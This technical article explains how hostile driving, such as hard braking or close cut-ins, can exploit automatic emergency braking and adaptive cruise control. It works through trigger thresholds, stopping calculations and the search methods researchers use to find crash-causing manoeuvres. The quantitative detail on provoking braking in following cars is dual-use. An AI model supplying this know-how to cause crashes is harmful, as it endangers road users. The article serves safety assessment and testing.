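# How hostile driving can exploit automatic emergency braking and collision avoidance systems

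## Collision avoidance systems and the driver who means harm

Many cars now brake, follow or steer automatically in response to the vehicles around them, so a driver who understands those responses can provoke them on purpose. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulated four cars travelling in single file along a straight highway, in traffic too dense to change lanes. The three rear cars kept their speed and spacing automatically. When the front car braked hard, two of the automated cars collided, and the front car drove on without being hit.

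The front car is the attacker vehicle, meaning a car whose driver or software moves it to cause a crash without tampering with any other car. A victim vehicle is a car whose automatic system the attacker triggers, and a third party is any other road user or object that collides with a victim vehicle. The crash took place in a simulator, between cars that kept only a few metres apart and had no human driver to step in. Anyone assessing a real system therefore has to establish whether such a manoeuvre exists for that system, and then whether the resulting crash reflects a fault in it.

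### What the systems control

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does nothing for almost all of a journey. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines AEB as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force to the driver's own braking. The driver does everything else. NHTSA classes AEB as momentary assistance and sums up the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor".

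AEB is now close to universal on new American cars. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to put it on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge requires little, since a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, and many current systems do far better. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for meeting a stricter federal standard from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It also asked for data on false activations, in which a car brakes when no collision is coming, and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

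Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap to the car in front. According to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, the driver chooses the speed and a close, medium or far following distance, and the car returns to its set speed when the slower car leaves the road. The driver still steers and watches the traffic. An attacker has to create what looks like an emergency to trigger AEB, but ACC adjusts to the vehicle ahead all the time, so whoever drives in front can continuously influence the car's speed. The automated cars in the simulated line used ACC.

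Full driving software handles more of the driving. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues tested two open-source examples in 2023, openpilot and Autoware. Openpilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and needs a human to supervise it. Autoware also plans a route and responds to obstacles, oncoming vehicles, pedestrians and cars that cut in. At the higher levels of automation, the software drives without human intervention, but only within defined areas.

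### From sensors to brakes

All of these systems work in roughly the same stages. The first is sensing, in which cameras supply images, radar measures distance and relative speed, and lidar, a laser scanner, returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Perception software turns this data into a list of objects, tracks each one and predicts where it will go. Planning software then chooses a response, which is a whole path in a full driving system, a speed in ACC, and little more than whether to brake and how hard in AEB. Finally, the actuation stage sends commands to the throttle, brakes and steering.

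*Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, by Berdich and Groza, describes an automatic emergency braking (AEB) design in which a front camera and a long-range radar detect the obstacle, and the car warns its driver with a sound and a light. The car then brakes in up to three stages, from gentle partial braking to stronger partial braking to full braking. European law also separates warning from action. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), the emergency phase begins when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

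An attacker who only drives affects this chain at its first step, and the information the system receives is true because a real car is slowing down. Later steps can fail, for instance when perception loses track of an object or prediction mistakes a swerve for a lane change. But a crash can happen without any such error. The controllers in the simulated line compute their acceleration from positions and speeds, and two cars can still collide because the second has too little road left to stop.

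Time to collision (TTC) and time gap are easy to confuse. TTC is the distance to the car in front divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if both speeds stay constant. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a TTC of 3 seconds. Time gap is the same distance divided by the following car's own speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s and 40 metres behind the next has a time gap of 2 seconds, regardless of the other car's speed.

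Time to collision (TTC) and time gap can give opposite indications of danger. If two cars are 7 metres apart and both travelling at 20 m/s, neither is gaining on the other, so there is no finite TTC and no sign of an impending crash, yet the time gap is only 0.35 seconds. If the front car slows to 15 m/s before the other reacts, the TTC falls below 1.5 seconds. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested spacings of 2 to 15 metres at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, so every time gap was below one second. Drivers in most of Europe and in the United States are advised to leave two seconds. The crash at the start of this section is therefore evidence about cars that follow very closely, and much weaker evidence about cars at ordinary distances.

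### A model of hostile vehicles in traffic

Even two seconds can be thin protection, as Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, worked out for a line of human drivers. Suppose that each car travels at speed v with a gap b in front, and that each driver needs a time δ to react to the car ahead. The braking distance d follows from equating the car's kinetic energy with the work of friction:

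d = v² / (2μg)

Here μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Delays add up along the line, because each driver waits for the one in front. The car in position λ has λ gaps of road available, but it covers λ reaction distances before its brakes come on. It crashes if λb is less than d + λvδ, which rearranges to:

λ < d / (b − vδ)

The number of crashed cars thus depends on the spare distance b − vδ, the part of each gap that remains after the driver's reaction time. At 130 km/h, a two-second gap is about 72 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car covers 54 of those metres before braking starts. The braking distance is 95 metres and the spare distance is 18, so about five cars crash. A further delay of 0.4 seconds cuts the spare distance to less than 4 metres and raises the number of crashed cars above 25. As the reaction time approaches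 two seconds, the number given by the formula grows without limit.

Groza's hostile vehicles produce that delay by holding back their brake lights, or they show their drivers a false speed so that everyone travels faster than they believe. The model is pessimistic in that it leaves out the distance the front car covers while braking, so it fits a line of cars running up against an obstacle better than a line behind a car that slows normally. It also uses human reaction times, though Groza notes that an automated driver can take the human's place. The arithmetic of the spare distance carries over, and a small loss of that distance can have a very large effect.

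### Driving, spoofing and hacking

Groza's attacker needs access to a car's electronics. Other attacks on driver assistance need something comparable but corrupt different parts of the system. Zhou, McCarty and colleagues (2023) altered the camera data of an ACC system built on a neural network, timing the changes for when they would be most dangerous. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) covers attacks on the messages that cars send one another, including false reports of emergency braking. In those tests, attacks on speed and motion data raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, and in one run a vehicle drove into the stationary sender. Berdich and Groza study attacks on the network inside the car that carries data between the camera, radar and brake controllers. Their attacker replays old messages, floods the network or injects random content.

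*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a case on the border between hostile driving and sensor deception. The attacker vehicle drives ahead of the victim vehicle and behaves normally in traffic, but it carries a rear display with misleading images. When the attacker switches the display off at a red light, the victim vehicle resumes its usual driving. The method belongs with sensor deception because it relies on the images to mislead the victim's software, even though the attacker has to drive carefully to keep them in view.

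Hostile driving in the strict sense leaves no forged message, altered image or odd hardware for an investigator to find, only a car that braked or changed lane, as cars routinely do. Song and colleagues call such manoeuvres "low liability" and give a real example in which a car passed a Tesla on the left and the Tesla's Autopilot steered off the road, so that its driver had to intervene. The other driver looked inconsiderate, but nothing in the episode pointed to malice. Their definition of low liability is narrow, mainly requiring that the attacker obey signs and signals, including speed limits, and keep to the correct side of the road. A court could still treat hard braking for no reason as reckless, and any cameras on the victim's car may have recorded it. Proving intent is harder than in a hacking case, but still possible.

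Repair is also harder because defenses against false data do not help when the data are true. Those defenses include authenticating messages, looking for intruders on the network and checking whether a reading is physically plausible, which Berdich and Groza find improves detection. A filter that ignored the attacker's sudden braking would also ignore a driver braking for a child, and a system that reacts more cautiously to everything will brake more often when it should not. Song and colleagues accordingly distinguish their findings from traditional software bugs, although the distinction is not perfectly sharp, since they removed one of their crashes by correcting a single configuration value.

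### How much worse than provoking a human?

The main argument for concern is that a manoeuvre that crashes one automated car may crash every car that runs the same software, whereas a reckless driver who unsettles one human learns little about the next. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, a report with US Department of Transportation funding, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) warn that malicious people could identify such a manoeuvre, spread it and repeat it around the world. To their knowledge, developers do not test for malicious physical interactions of this kind.

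Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that an attacker who brakes hard in front of a human driver runs a real risk of being hit from behind, while one who has studied an automated car in simulation can be fairly confident that it will stop in time. The danger is then mainly to the cars behind the automated car.

Both arguments depend on how reliably a manoeuvre carries over from one encounter to the next, and the evidence on this is mixed. Two cars with identical ACC may be set to different following distances, and the weather and surrounding traffic change. When Song and colleagues replayed manoeuvres from ACERO, their search tool, with small random errors in the controls, only about a quarter still worked. They also saw no single trajectory that crashed both openpilot and Autoware, which fits the idea that these weaknesses belong to particular software but limits how widely any one of them can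 be exploited. The attacker's safety also depends on spacing. At the shortest spacings in the *D4+* simulations, the car behind often ran into the attacker. Still, an attacker who can try again on thousands of similar cars does not need a high success rate. Identical software seems a sound reason to test, but a considerably weaker basis for predicting mass crashes.

Human drivers can also be provoked into crashes, as Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge. They also crash when no one is attacking them, and Groza cites a 259-car pile-up on a German motorway in 2009. An automated car may react sooner than the 1.5 seconds usual for a person, and could well do better in many encounters with a hostile driver. An assessor who finds a manoeuvre that crashes an automated car still does not know whether a competent human in the same seat would have avoided the crash.

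### How the research developed

The earliest work concerned cars travelling in close formation. Gerdes, Winstead and Heaslip (2013) and Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma (2015) studied attacks on platoons, groups of vehicles that follow one another under automatic control, and Dunn (2015) examined how malicious drivers could exploit streams of ACC cars. Groza's traffic models followed in 2017. In 2020 researchers began testing driving software with automated searches, starting with *AV-FUZZER*, which varies the manoeuvres of surrounding traffic. Salgado, Quijano and colleagues (2022) searched for braking attacks on collision avoidance systems, and Song and colleagues (2023) added steering and throttle to the search. Hernandez, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues (2024) returned to lines of ACC cars in *D4*, the forerunner of *D4+*. Most recently, in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving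 Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to drive the attacker vehicle, both on a single lane and on a multi-lane highway.

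## How the system decides to brake

All of the attacks described so far depend on the rule that triggers automatic braking. Many times a second, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) controller selects an object ahead, estimates how soon the car would reach it and compares that time with a set of thresholds. Another driver can change nearly everything the controller compares with the thresholds, though not the thresholds themselves.

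Carmakers rarely publish their braking rules. A useful substitute is *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a worked example from MathWorks, whose Simulink software the car industry commonly uses to design braking controllers. It is a teaching design and does not represent any particular car, but it covers the whole sequence from detection to full braking.

### Selecting the object

The perception software tracks a list of objects but sends the braking controller the position and velocity of only one, which MathWorks calls the most important object. In ordinary traffic this is usually the nearest vehicle in the car's own path. Berdich and Groza's *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434* identifies three main inputs to the controller: the distance to the object and its relative speed, both from the camera and radar unit, and the car's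 own speed, from the stability control unit.

Raw measurements are noisy, so the tracker smooths them, often with a Kalman filter. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that tracks an object's distance, velocity and acceleration, both along the road and across it. At each step, the filter predicts the next values from the current ones, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. Smoothing keeps a single bad reading from causing an emergency stop. It also slows the response to real changes, so when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard, the estimate can understate the braking for a few steps.

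Any driver who changes lanes can change which object the system selects. A car that cuts in becomes the new object, at a distance its driver has chosen, and a car that leaves the lane can expose a slower vehicle it had been hiding. In both cases, the system starts its calculation when the gap is already short, without the gradual approach that normally precedes a warning.

### Warning, partial braking and full braking

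MathWorks compares the time to collision (TTC) with a stopping time, which is how long the car would need to brake to a standstill:

stopping time = own speed / braking deceleration

The two partial braking stages and full braking each have their own stopping time, which serves as the threshold for that stage. The gentlest stage takes longest to stop the car, so the time to collision (TTC) falls below its threshold first. The warning comes even earlier because its threshold adds the driver's reaction time to the time the driver's braking would take.

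In one simulated test, a child runs into the road from behind parked cars. The sensors detect the child 2.3 seconds into the test, and the warning starts immediately. The first braking stage begins at 2.4 seconds and the second at 2.5, and the car stops at 3.9 seconds, about 2.4 metres from the child. The warning is supposed to give the driver time to act, but here it comes only a tenth of a second before the first braking stage. A vehicle that cuts in close could shorten the sequence in the same way.

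Designs use the early stages differently. MathWorks' *Model-Based Approach to Resource-Efficient Object Fusion for an Autonomous Braking System* (2015) describes a system from the truck maker Scania that sounds an alarm, then applies a fairly harsh warning brake, and brakes fully only if the driver still does nothing. Even the warning brake slows the truck, so the traffic behind has to respond.

In the MathWorks rule, TTC depends on the closing speed but the stopping time depends on the car's own speed, which matters on a motorway. If full braking is 9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s has a stopping time of 3.3 seconds, so the rule calls for full braking once the car is within 20 metres of another travelling ahead at 24 m/s. Under full braking, the gap would shrink by only 2 metres before the speeds matched. A production car that followed the rule exactly would brake hard in everyday traffic,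 and a driver ahead could trigger this just by easing off the accelerator.

The warning rule that Ma and colleagues use depends on closing speed throughout. The driver gets a red warning when the gap is no more than

1.2v + v² / (0.8g)

where v is the closing speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the distance closed during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, and the second is the distance needed to lose the closing speed at 0.4g. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the warning comes at about 25 metres, which is a TTC of 2.5 seconds. The Kalman filter estimates how hard the car ahead is braking, but this rule makes no direct use of that estimate.

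### The stopping condition

Simple mechanics show whether a threshold is early enough. Suppose that a car is a distance d behind another and closing at speed v. If the lead car holds its speed and the car behind brakes at a constant rate b, the closing speed reaches zero after a time v/b. The gap shrinks by v²/(2b) in the meantime, so the cars avoid contact if d is at least that large. When braking starts at a TTC threshold T, the gap is vT, and the condition becomes:

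T ≥ v / (2b), or equivalently v ≤ 2bT

With T = 1.5 seconds and b = 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the largest safe closing speed is 27 m/s.

If the lead car is itself braking at a rate a, the closing speed falls only at the difference between the two rates, so b − a replaces b:

v ≤ 2(b − a)T

A lead car braking at 4 m/s² cuts the largest safe closing speed from 27 to 15 m/s. This calculation holds while the lead car is moving. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the cars take three seconds to match speeds, and the lead car slows by 12 m/s in that time. If the lead car would stop sooner, the assessor should compare the two cars' full stopping distances instead, which gives a less severe result.

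Brakes also take time to build up force. With a delay of 0.3 seconds between the trigger and the braking, the limit drops from 27 to about 22 m/s against a lead car holding a steady speed. Against a lead car braking at 4 m/s², it drops from 15 to about 9 m/s, because the closing speed keeps growing during the delay.

The TTC calculation treats both vehicles' speeds as constant. This is often accurate enough over a second or two of ordinary driving, but the driver in front can make the assumption false by braking.

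The same assumption can delay the trigger. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart, when the front one begins to brake at 4 m/s² and the driver behind does nothing. The TTC takes two seconds to fall to 1.5 seconds, by which time the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s. AEB braking at 9 m/s² then uses 6.4 metres of that gap, so the cars do not collide. But the car behind has braked more than twice as hard as the car in front, and a third driver following it has to respond to that harder braking.

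A controller can allow for the lead car's braking by calculating the deceleration its own car needs to avoid contact. If the lead car stays in motion, this is a + v²/(2d), where a is the lead car's deceleration, v is the closing speed and d is the gap. This removes the error in TTC but makes the system easier to trigger. If the threshold is 6 m/s², a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² pushes the required deceleration above it as soon as the tracker detects the braking, even when the gap is long and the closing speed is still close to zero. The driver in front may release the brake a moment later. Designers can require the braking to last for some minimum time before the system responds, but this also delays the response to a real emergency.

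### Release, override and operating speeds

MathWorks describes when each braking stage begins but doesn't state the rule for ending it. A controller might release the brakes when the closing speed reaches zero, when the object leaves the path or when the car stops. Using exactly the same threshold to start and stop braking would be impractical, because small fluctuations in the estimates would switch the brakes on and off. Controllers usually avoid this by braking for some extra time. An attacker who slows and then pulls away could therefore keep the victim's vehicle braking while the gap is opening.

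In Berdich and Groza's model, the throttle stays at zero while AEB is active, then returns to the level a speed controller sets. In a car without cruise control, the driver decides when to accelerate again, but a car using adaptive cruise control (ACC) may speed up by itself towards the vehicle that just made it brake.

Drivers can usually interrupt the braking. European law on AEB for lorries and buses requires a way to do so, and gives pressing the accelerator to the floor and using the indicator as examples. Berdich and Groza rate AEB as "controllable in general", the mildest controllability class in the functional safety standard ISO 26262, because the driver can always override it. They also warn that drivers may trust a compromised system. Their rating looks too lenient for provoked braking. In the example of two cars 20 metres apart, the emergency braking lasts about 1.6 seconds. With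 the 1.2-second reaction time that Ma and colleagues use in their warning rule, a driver would have only the last 0.4 seconds to override it, when the car has already slowed sharply.

Systems also work only within certain speed ranges. The 2024 US rule requires AEB to work at forward speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, but its deadline is still years away, and cars now on the road may have narrower ranges. An assessor should test just above and below each limit, since a manoeuvre that triggers AEB at one speed may produce no response at a slightly different one.

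### Why the thresholds are late

Braking earlier would let the system avoid collisions at higher closing speeds, but it would also cause more false activations, because many close approaches end harmlessly. Raising T from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds would lift the largest safe closing speed from 27 to 45 m/s against a lead car at constant speed, and from 15 to 25 m/s against one braking at 4 m/s². But a car may be travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind one that has slowed to 5 m/s to turn off the road. The TTC is 2 seconds, but the slower car will usually be gone before the other arrives. The system would brake unnecessarily here with a threshold of 2.5 seconds, but not with one of 1.5 seconds.

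At high closing speeds, the driver's ability to steer away complicates the decision to brake. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres across, whatever the closing speed. At a closing speed of 27 m/s, braking must begin 1.5 seconds before impact to avoid contact. For the next 0.6 seconds, an alert driver could still swerve around the obstacle even though braking alone can no longer prevent a crash. If the system waits until swerving is also impossible, it will brake too late to prevent the crash.

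Late braking can still make the crash much less severe. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and braking at 9 m/s², a closing speed of 30 m/s drops to about 9.5 m/s at impact. If the lead car is braking at 4 m/s², the closing speed at impact is about 21 m/s. A hostile driver can therefore remove much of the benefit by braking, even when AEB works as designed. Earlier thresholds would restore some of it but would also give the attacker more ways to trigger the brakes.

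### Evidence that AEB prevents crashes

The largest body of field evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. Lighter vehicles had roughly 4% fewer such crashes for every 1,000 pounds less they weighed. All the AEB vehicles also had forward collision warning, so these figures measure the combined effect of the warning and the braking.

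The benefit is greater for crashes that hurt people. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) puts the reduction at 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, compared with 49.1% for all crashes. This difference is expected from the stopping calculation, because AEB slows the car even in many crashes it cannot prevent. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* puts the reduction in these injury crashes at nearly 60% for newer models.

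Cars with AEB may cover more miles than cars without it, or travel on busier roads, so comparing crash counts alone could mislead. PARTS corrects for this by also counting how often other vehicles hit the same cars from behind, assuming that AEB has little effect on being hit. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) gives the counts for a smaller sample of sport utility vehicles and pickups. Those with AEB hit another vehicle from behind 6,104 times and were hit from behind 25,925 times, a ratio of 0.24. Those without it hit another vehicle from behind 5,213 times and were hit from behind 10,502 times, a ratio of 0.50. The ratio with AEB is 53% lower, and the estimated benefit is 48% after adjusting for factors such as model year and state. When PARTS used recorded mileage instead of hits from behind, the estimated benefit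 was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 53%.

The mileage data also provide an indirect check on unwanted braking, because a car that often brakes hard without good reason should be hit from behind more often. Vehicles with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often per mile, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. A second calculation that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 14% fewer hits to 3% more. In an earlier generation of cars, those with both warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often. The newer result is reassuring about ordinary traffic but is weak evidence about hostile driving, because a handful of provoked crashes would not be noticeable among 36,000 rear hits.

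An assessor also cannot apply the 49% figure directly to a particular car. PARTS publishes combined results across manufacturers, and its data show whether a car had AEB but not whether the system was switched on.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a vehicle ran into the one ahead, and found AEB vehicles overrepresented on curves, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers. These associations do not measure how well AEB worked, but two of them have plausible mechanical explanations. A curve makes it harder to tell which vehicle is in the car's path, and a slippery surface reduces the available braking, b. If snow cuts b from 9 to 3 m/s², the largest safe closing speed at a 1.5-second threshold falls from 27 to 9 m/s. Tests run only on straight, dry roads would miss both problems.

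### Evidence of false activation

There is much less evidence on false activation. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected deceleration that it had opened four years earlier, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This finding does not rule out that the cars sometimes braked without cause, and it provides no rate of false activations per mile to compare with the 49% reduction in crashes.

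Such a rate is hard to obtain because most police data come from crashes. If a car brakes unnecessarily and no one hits it, the only record may be a complaint from the driver.

Even a complete count might leave out provoked braking. Suppose the attacker's vehicle slows sharply and then accelerates away. At the speeds the system measured, the two vehicles were on course to collide until the attacker accelerated, so an engineer could reasonably log the event as a correct activation. The assessor therefore needs a record of what the system measured and decided throughout the encounter, as well as whether it braked. The table lists the decisions that another driver can influence.

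| Decision | How another driver can influence it | What the assessor should record |
|---|---|---|
| Object selection | Cutting in, or leaving the lane and exposing a slower vehicle | The selected object and the time of each switch; the estimated gap and closing speed beside their true values |
| Trigger | Braking, which raises the closing speed and makes the constant-speed assumption false | The rule and its thresholds; TTC and required deceleration at the warning and at each braking stage; the delay before the car slows; the operating speed range |
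| Release | Pulling away or changing lanes after the braking has begun | The condition that ends the braking; how long it continues after the gap starts to open; the speed lost; any driver override and its timing |
| Resumption of speed | Staying close ahead after the release, or slowing again | Whether the driver or ACC restores the speed; the acceleration; how soon a second activation can follow |

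## Stating the attacker's limits and what counts as a failure

If a search program can drive the attacker vehicle without limits, the easiest crash to find is a direct hit on the victim vehicle, which Song and colleagues call the greedy solution. When they removed their limits on the attacker and ran 100 extra test cases, the two vehicles collided 24 times in car-following tests and 27 times in cut-in tests. Engineers learn almost nothing from these crashes, because any driver can cause a crash by deliberately hitting another car.

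Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had the same problem with pedestrians. Their method searches for the most likely ways a system can fail, and without further guidance it mostly produced collisions that the car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that had already stopped. They then counted a collision only if the car had broken rules for responding to danger. After that change, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

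The assessor has to decide in advance what the attacker knows, controls and refuses to do, and then define failure precisely enough for a computer to check.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which control software the victim vehicle runs and can measure its speed and relative position with a camera or lidar. Knowing the software helps mainly by letting the attacker rehearse in a simulator. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020), the attacker sees the positions and speeds of nearby cars and the victim vehicle's current action, but not the policy that produces the action.

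Unlike a driver, ACERO's search program can try a command, rewind the simulation and try another, keeping whichever brings the victim vehicle closest to failure. This produces a fixed trajectory that a person or a computer can replay. In *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (Capito, Weng and colleagues, 2020), the test vehicles instead adjust their paths as the victim vehicle responds. Replayed manoeuvres are an easier test for a system to pass, because an attacker who can react is harder to escape.

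The attacker in *D4+* may apply any throttle, braking or steering but may not reverse. In the simulated line of cars, the program controls only speed, using a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). How finely the attacker can control the car affects how many types of manoeuvre are found. *AV-FUZZER*, which gives broad instructions such as "change lanes", found only seven of the 28 types that ACERO found.

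Some search programs control things a hostile driver cannot, such as sensor noise. The one used by Corso and colleagues set the noise in the car's sensors as well as the pedestrian's movements, and in one of their example crashes the car failed to stop because of the noise. An assessor who wants realistic noise should let it vary at random instead of letting the search program set it.

### The two-part goal

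In a line of cars, the attacker wants two of the others to collide and wants to stay out of it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write this goal in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens during a run and when. They number the attacker vehicle 0 and the cars behind it 1 to N. The statement φᵢ means that the distance between car i and the car behind it is greater than a chosen safe distance. The goal is:

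F (¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₙ₋₁) ∧ G φ₀, where n = N

F means "at some moment", G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if at some moment at least one pair of neighbouring cars behind the attacker is no farther apart than the safe distance, and at every moment the first car behind the attacker is farther from the attacker than the safe distance. With four cars, the pairs that count towards the crash goal are cars 1 and 2, and cars 2 and 3.

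The assessor still has several choices to make before using the formula, including how to measure distance. The formula uses the distance between the cars' centres, but the experiments set following distances from bumper to bumper. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, their bumpers touch when their centres are 4.5 metres apart, so a safe distance of 2 metres between centres would miss every rear-end crash. Measuring from bumper to bumper avoids this.

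The safe distance must also be shorter than the normal following distance. Cars set to follow at 2 metres would violate a 2-metre safe distance before the attacker did anything. If the safe distance is above zero, near misses count towards the crash goal. An assessor who wants to count only real crashes can require contact between the other cars and keep a wider margin for the attacker.

Metric temporal logic allows a time limit on each part of the goal, though the *D4+* formula omits these limits. The safety part should also cover some time after the crash, because a simulation that stops at the first collision can't show whether another car would have hit the attacker a second later.

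The formula also leaves out causation. Two cars might collide because their controllers are badly tuned, whatever the car in front does. A comparison run with the attacker vehicle driving normally, or absent, would reveal this. After an Autoware car hit a parked police vehicle, Song and colleagues ran the scenario without the attacker, and the car stopped in time.

### The robustness value

A yes-or-no answer gives a search little help, because most runs end without a crash and those runs all get the same answer. The robustness value measures how close each run came to a failure. For the statement "the gap is greater than 2 metres", it is the gap in metres minus 2. Gaps of 6, 3 and 1 metres give values of +4, +1 and −1, so the statement is true in the first two cases and false in the third.

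The value of the whole goal combines the values of its parts. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger value, and "and" takes the smaller. "At some moment" takes the largest value during the run, and "at every moment" takes the smallest. Suppose the smallest gaps in a four-car run are 6 metres behind the attacker, 3 metres between cars 1 and 2, and 1 metre between cars 2 and 3. The two pairs in the crash goal have values of −1 and +1. A crash in either pair is enough, so the crash goal scores +1. The attacker's safety scores +4. The whole goal requires both, so it takes the smaller score, +1. This is positive, so the attacker succeeded.

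The table adds three other runs with the same safe distance.

| Smallest gap behind attacker | Smallest gap, cars 1 and 2 | Smallest gap, cars 2 and 3 | Crash goal | Attacker's safety | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m | 1 m | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| 6 m | 3 m | 5 m | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| 6 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | −0.5 | +4 | −0.5 |
| 1 m | 3 m | 1 m | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither run with a 5-metre gap meets the goal, but one scores −0.5 and the other −1, so a search program can try more manoeuvres like the higher-scoring one. In the last run, the other cars came as close as in the successful run, but the attacker failed because the car behind it was only 1 metre away.

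Many optimisation methods need a gradient, which shows how the result would change if each input changed slightly. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues have no gradient because the simulator returns the cars' paths without a formula for how they depend on the attacker's commands, and the value can change abruptly when a controller switches mode or a different pair becomes the closest. A global optimiser needs only the value. It chooses a set of commands, runs the simulation, calculates the value and uses the results so far to choose the next set.

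Song and colleagues tested how much this guidance helps by choosing commands without it. They report that the unguided search succeeded in 1.4% of test cases and that the guided search succeeded about 3.5 times as often. But they also count 16 unguided successes in 700 cases, which is 2.3%. At that rate guidance would still help, but the ratio would be closer to two.

The value does not reflect how severe a crash is. The gap between the cars cannot shrink below zero, so with a 2-metre safe distance the crash goal never scores above +2, whether the cars touch at walking pace or collide at high speed. An assessor who cares about severity has to add the speed difference at impact. If the two goals are combined by taking the smaller score, a manoeuvre that brings the other cars closer to a crash also does not raise the combined score while the attacker's own safety score is the lower one.

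The meaning of a positive or negative value also differs between studies. In *D4+*, a positive value means that the attacker succeeded, so the search is for higher values. Song and colleagues score the victim vehicle's safety, so a negative value means that the victim failed and the search is for lower values. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues treat zero as undecided, but Song and colleagues count it as a violation in their presentation of ACERO.

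### ACERO's limits and safety requirements

The two-part goal suits a single line of cars. On a road with junctions, pedestrians and several lanes, the attacker has many more ways to behave unrealistically, so Song and colleagues impose seven limits.

| Limit on the attacker vehicle | How ACERO expresses it |
|---|---|
| Obey signals and signs | No violation, including of speed limits |
| Drive in the correct direction | Direction of travel matches the road |
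| Do not use throttle and brake together | Never both at once |
| Use moderate commands | Throttle, brake and steering each below 0.6, where 1 is the maximum |
| Do not crash | Time to collision (TTC) with other traffic stays above zero |
| Keep a safe distance when following | TTC with the car in front stays above a threshold |
| Keep a safe distance when changing lanes | TTC with the other car stays above a threshold |

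The 0.6 cap on brake commands is meant to rule out brake-checking, in which a driver brakes hard to threaten the car behind. The cap is imprecise because a command sets a fraction of the vehicle's maximum braking, which varies between vehicles. ACERO chooses the attacker vehicle from 27 models, including trucks, so the same command can produce different decelerations. A limit in m/s² would be easier to compare with real driving. The two safe-distance rules cover the attacker's approach to a car in front and its lane changes, so once the attacker is ahead of the victim vehicle, only the command cap and the ban on crashing limit how it slows down.

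Song and colleagues drew the requirements for the victim vehicle from NHTSA's safety standards, which took two of them 2.5 hours in total. The table uses the levels defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, a system supports both steering and speed, and at Levels 3 and 4, it can drive the vehicle under certain conditions.

| Requirement for the victim vehicle | Level | Condition at every moment |
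|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 2 | Distance to the area outside the lane is above zero |
| Stay out of forbidden areas | 3–4 | Distance to the area is above zero |
| Follow the car ahead safely | 2 | TTC exceeds human reaction time plus stopping time |
| Respond to static obstacles | 3–4 | TTC exceeds stopping time |
| Respond to cut-ins and lane changes | 3–4 | TTC exceeds stopping time |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles that encroach | 3–4 | TTC exceeds stopping time |
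| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists, animals and other moving objects | 3–4 | TTC exceeds stopping time |

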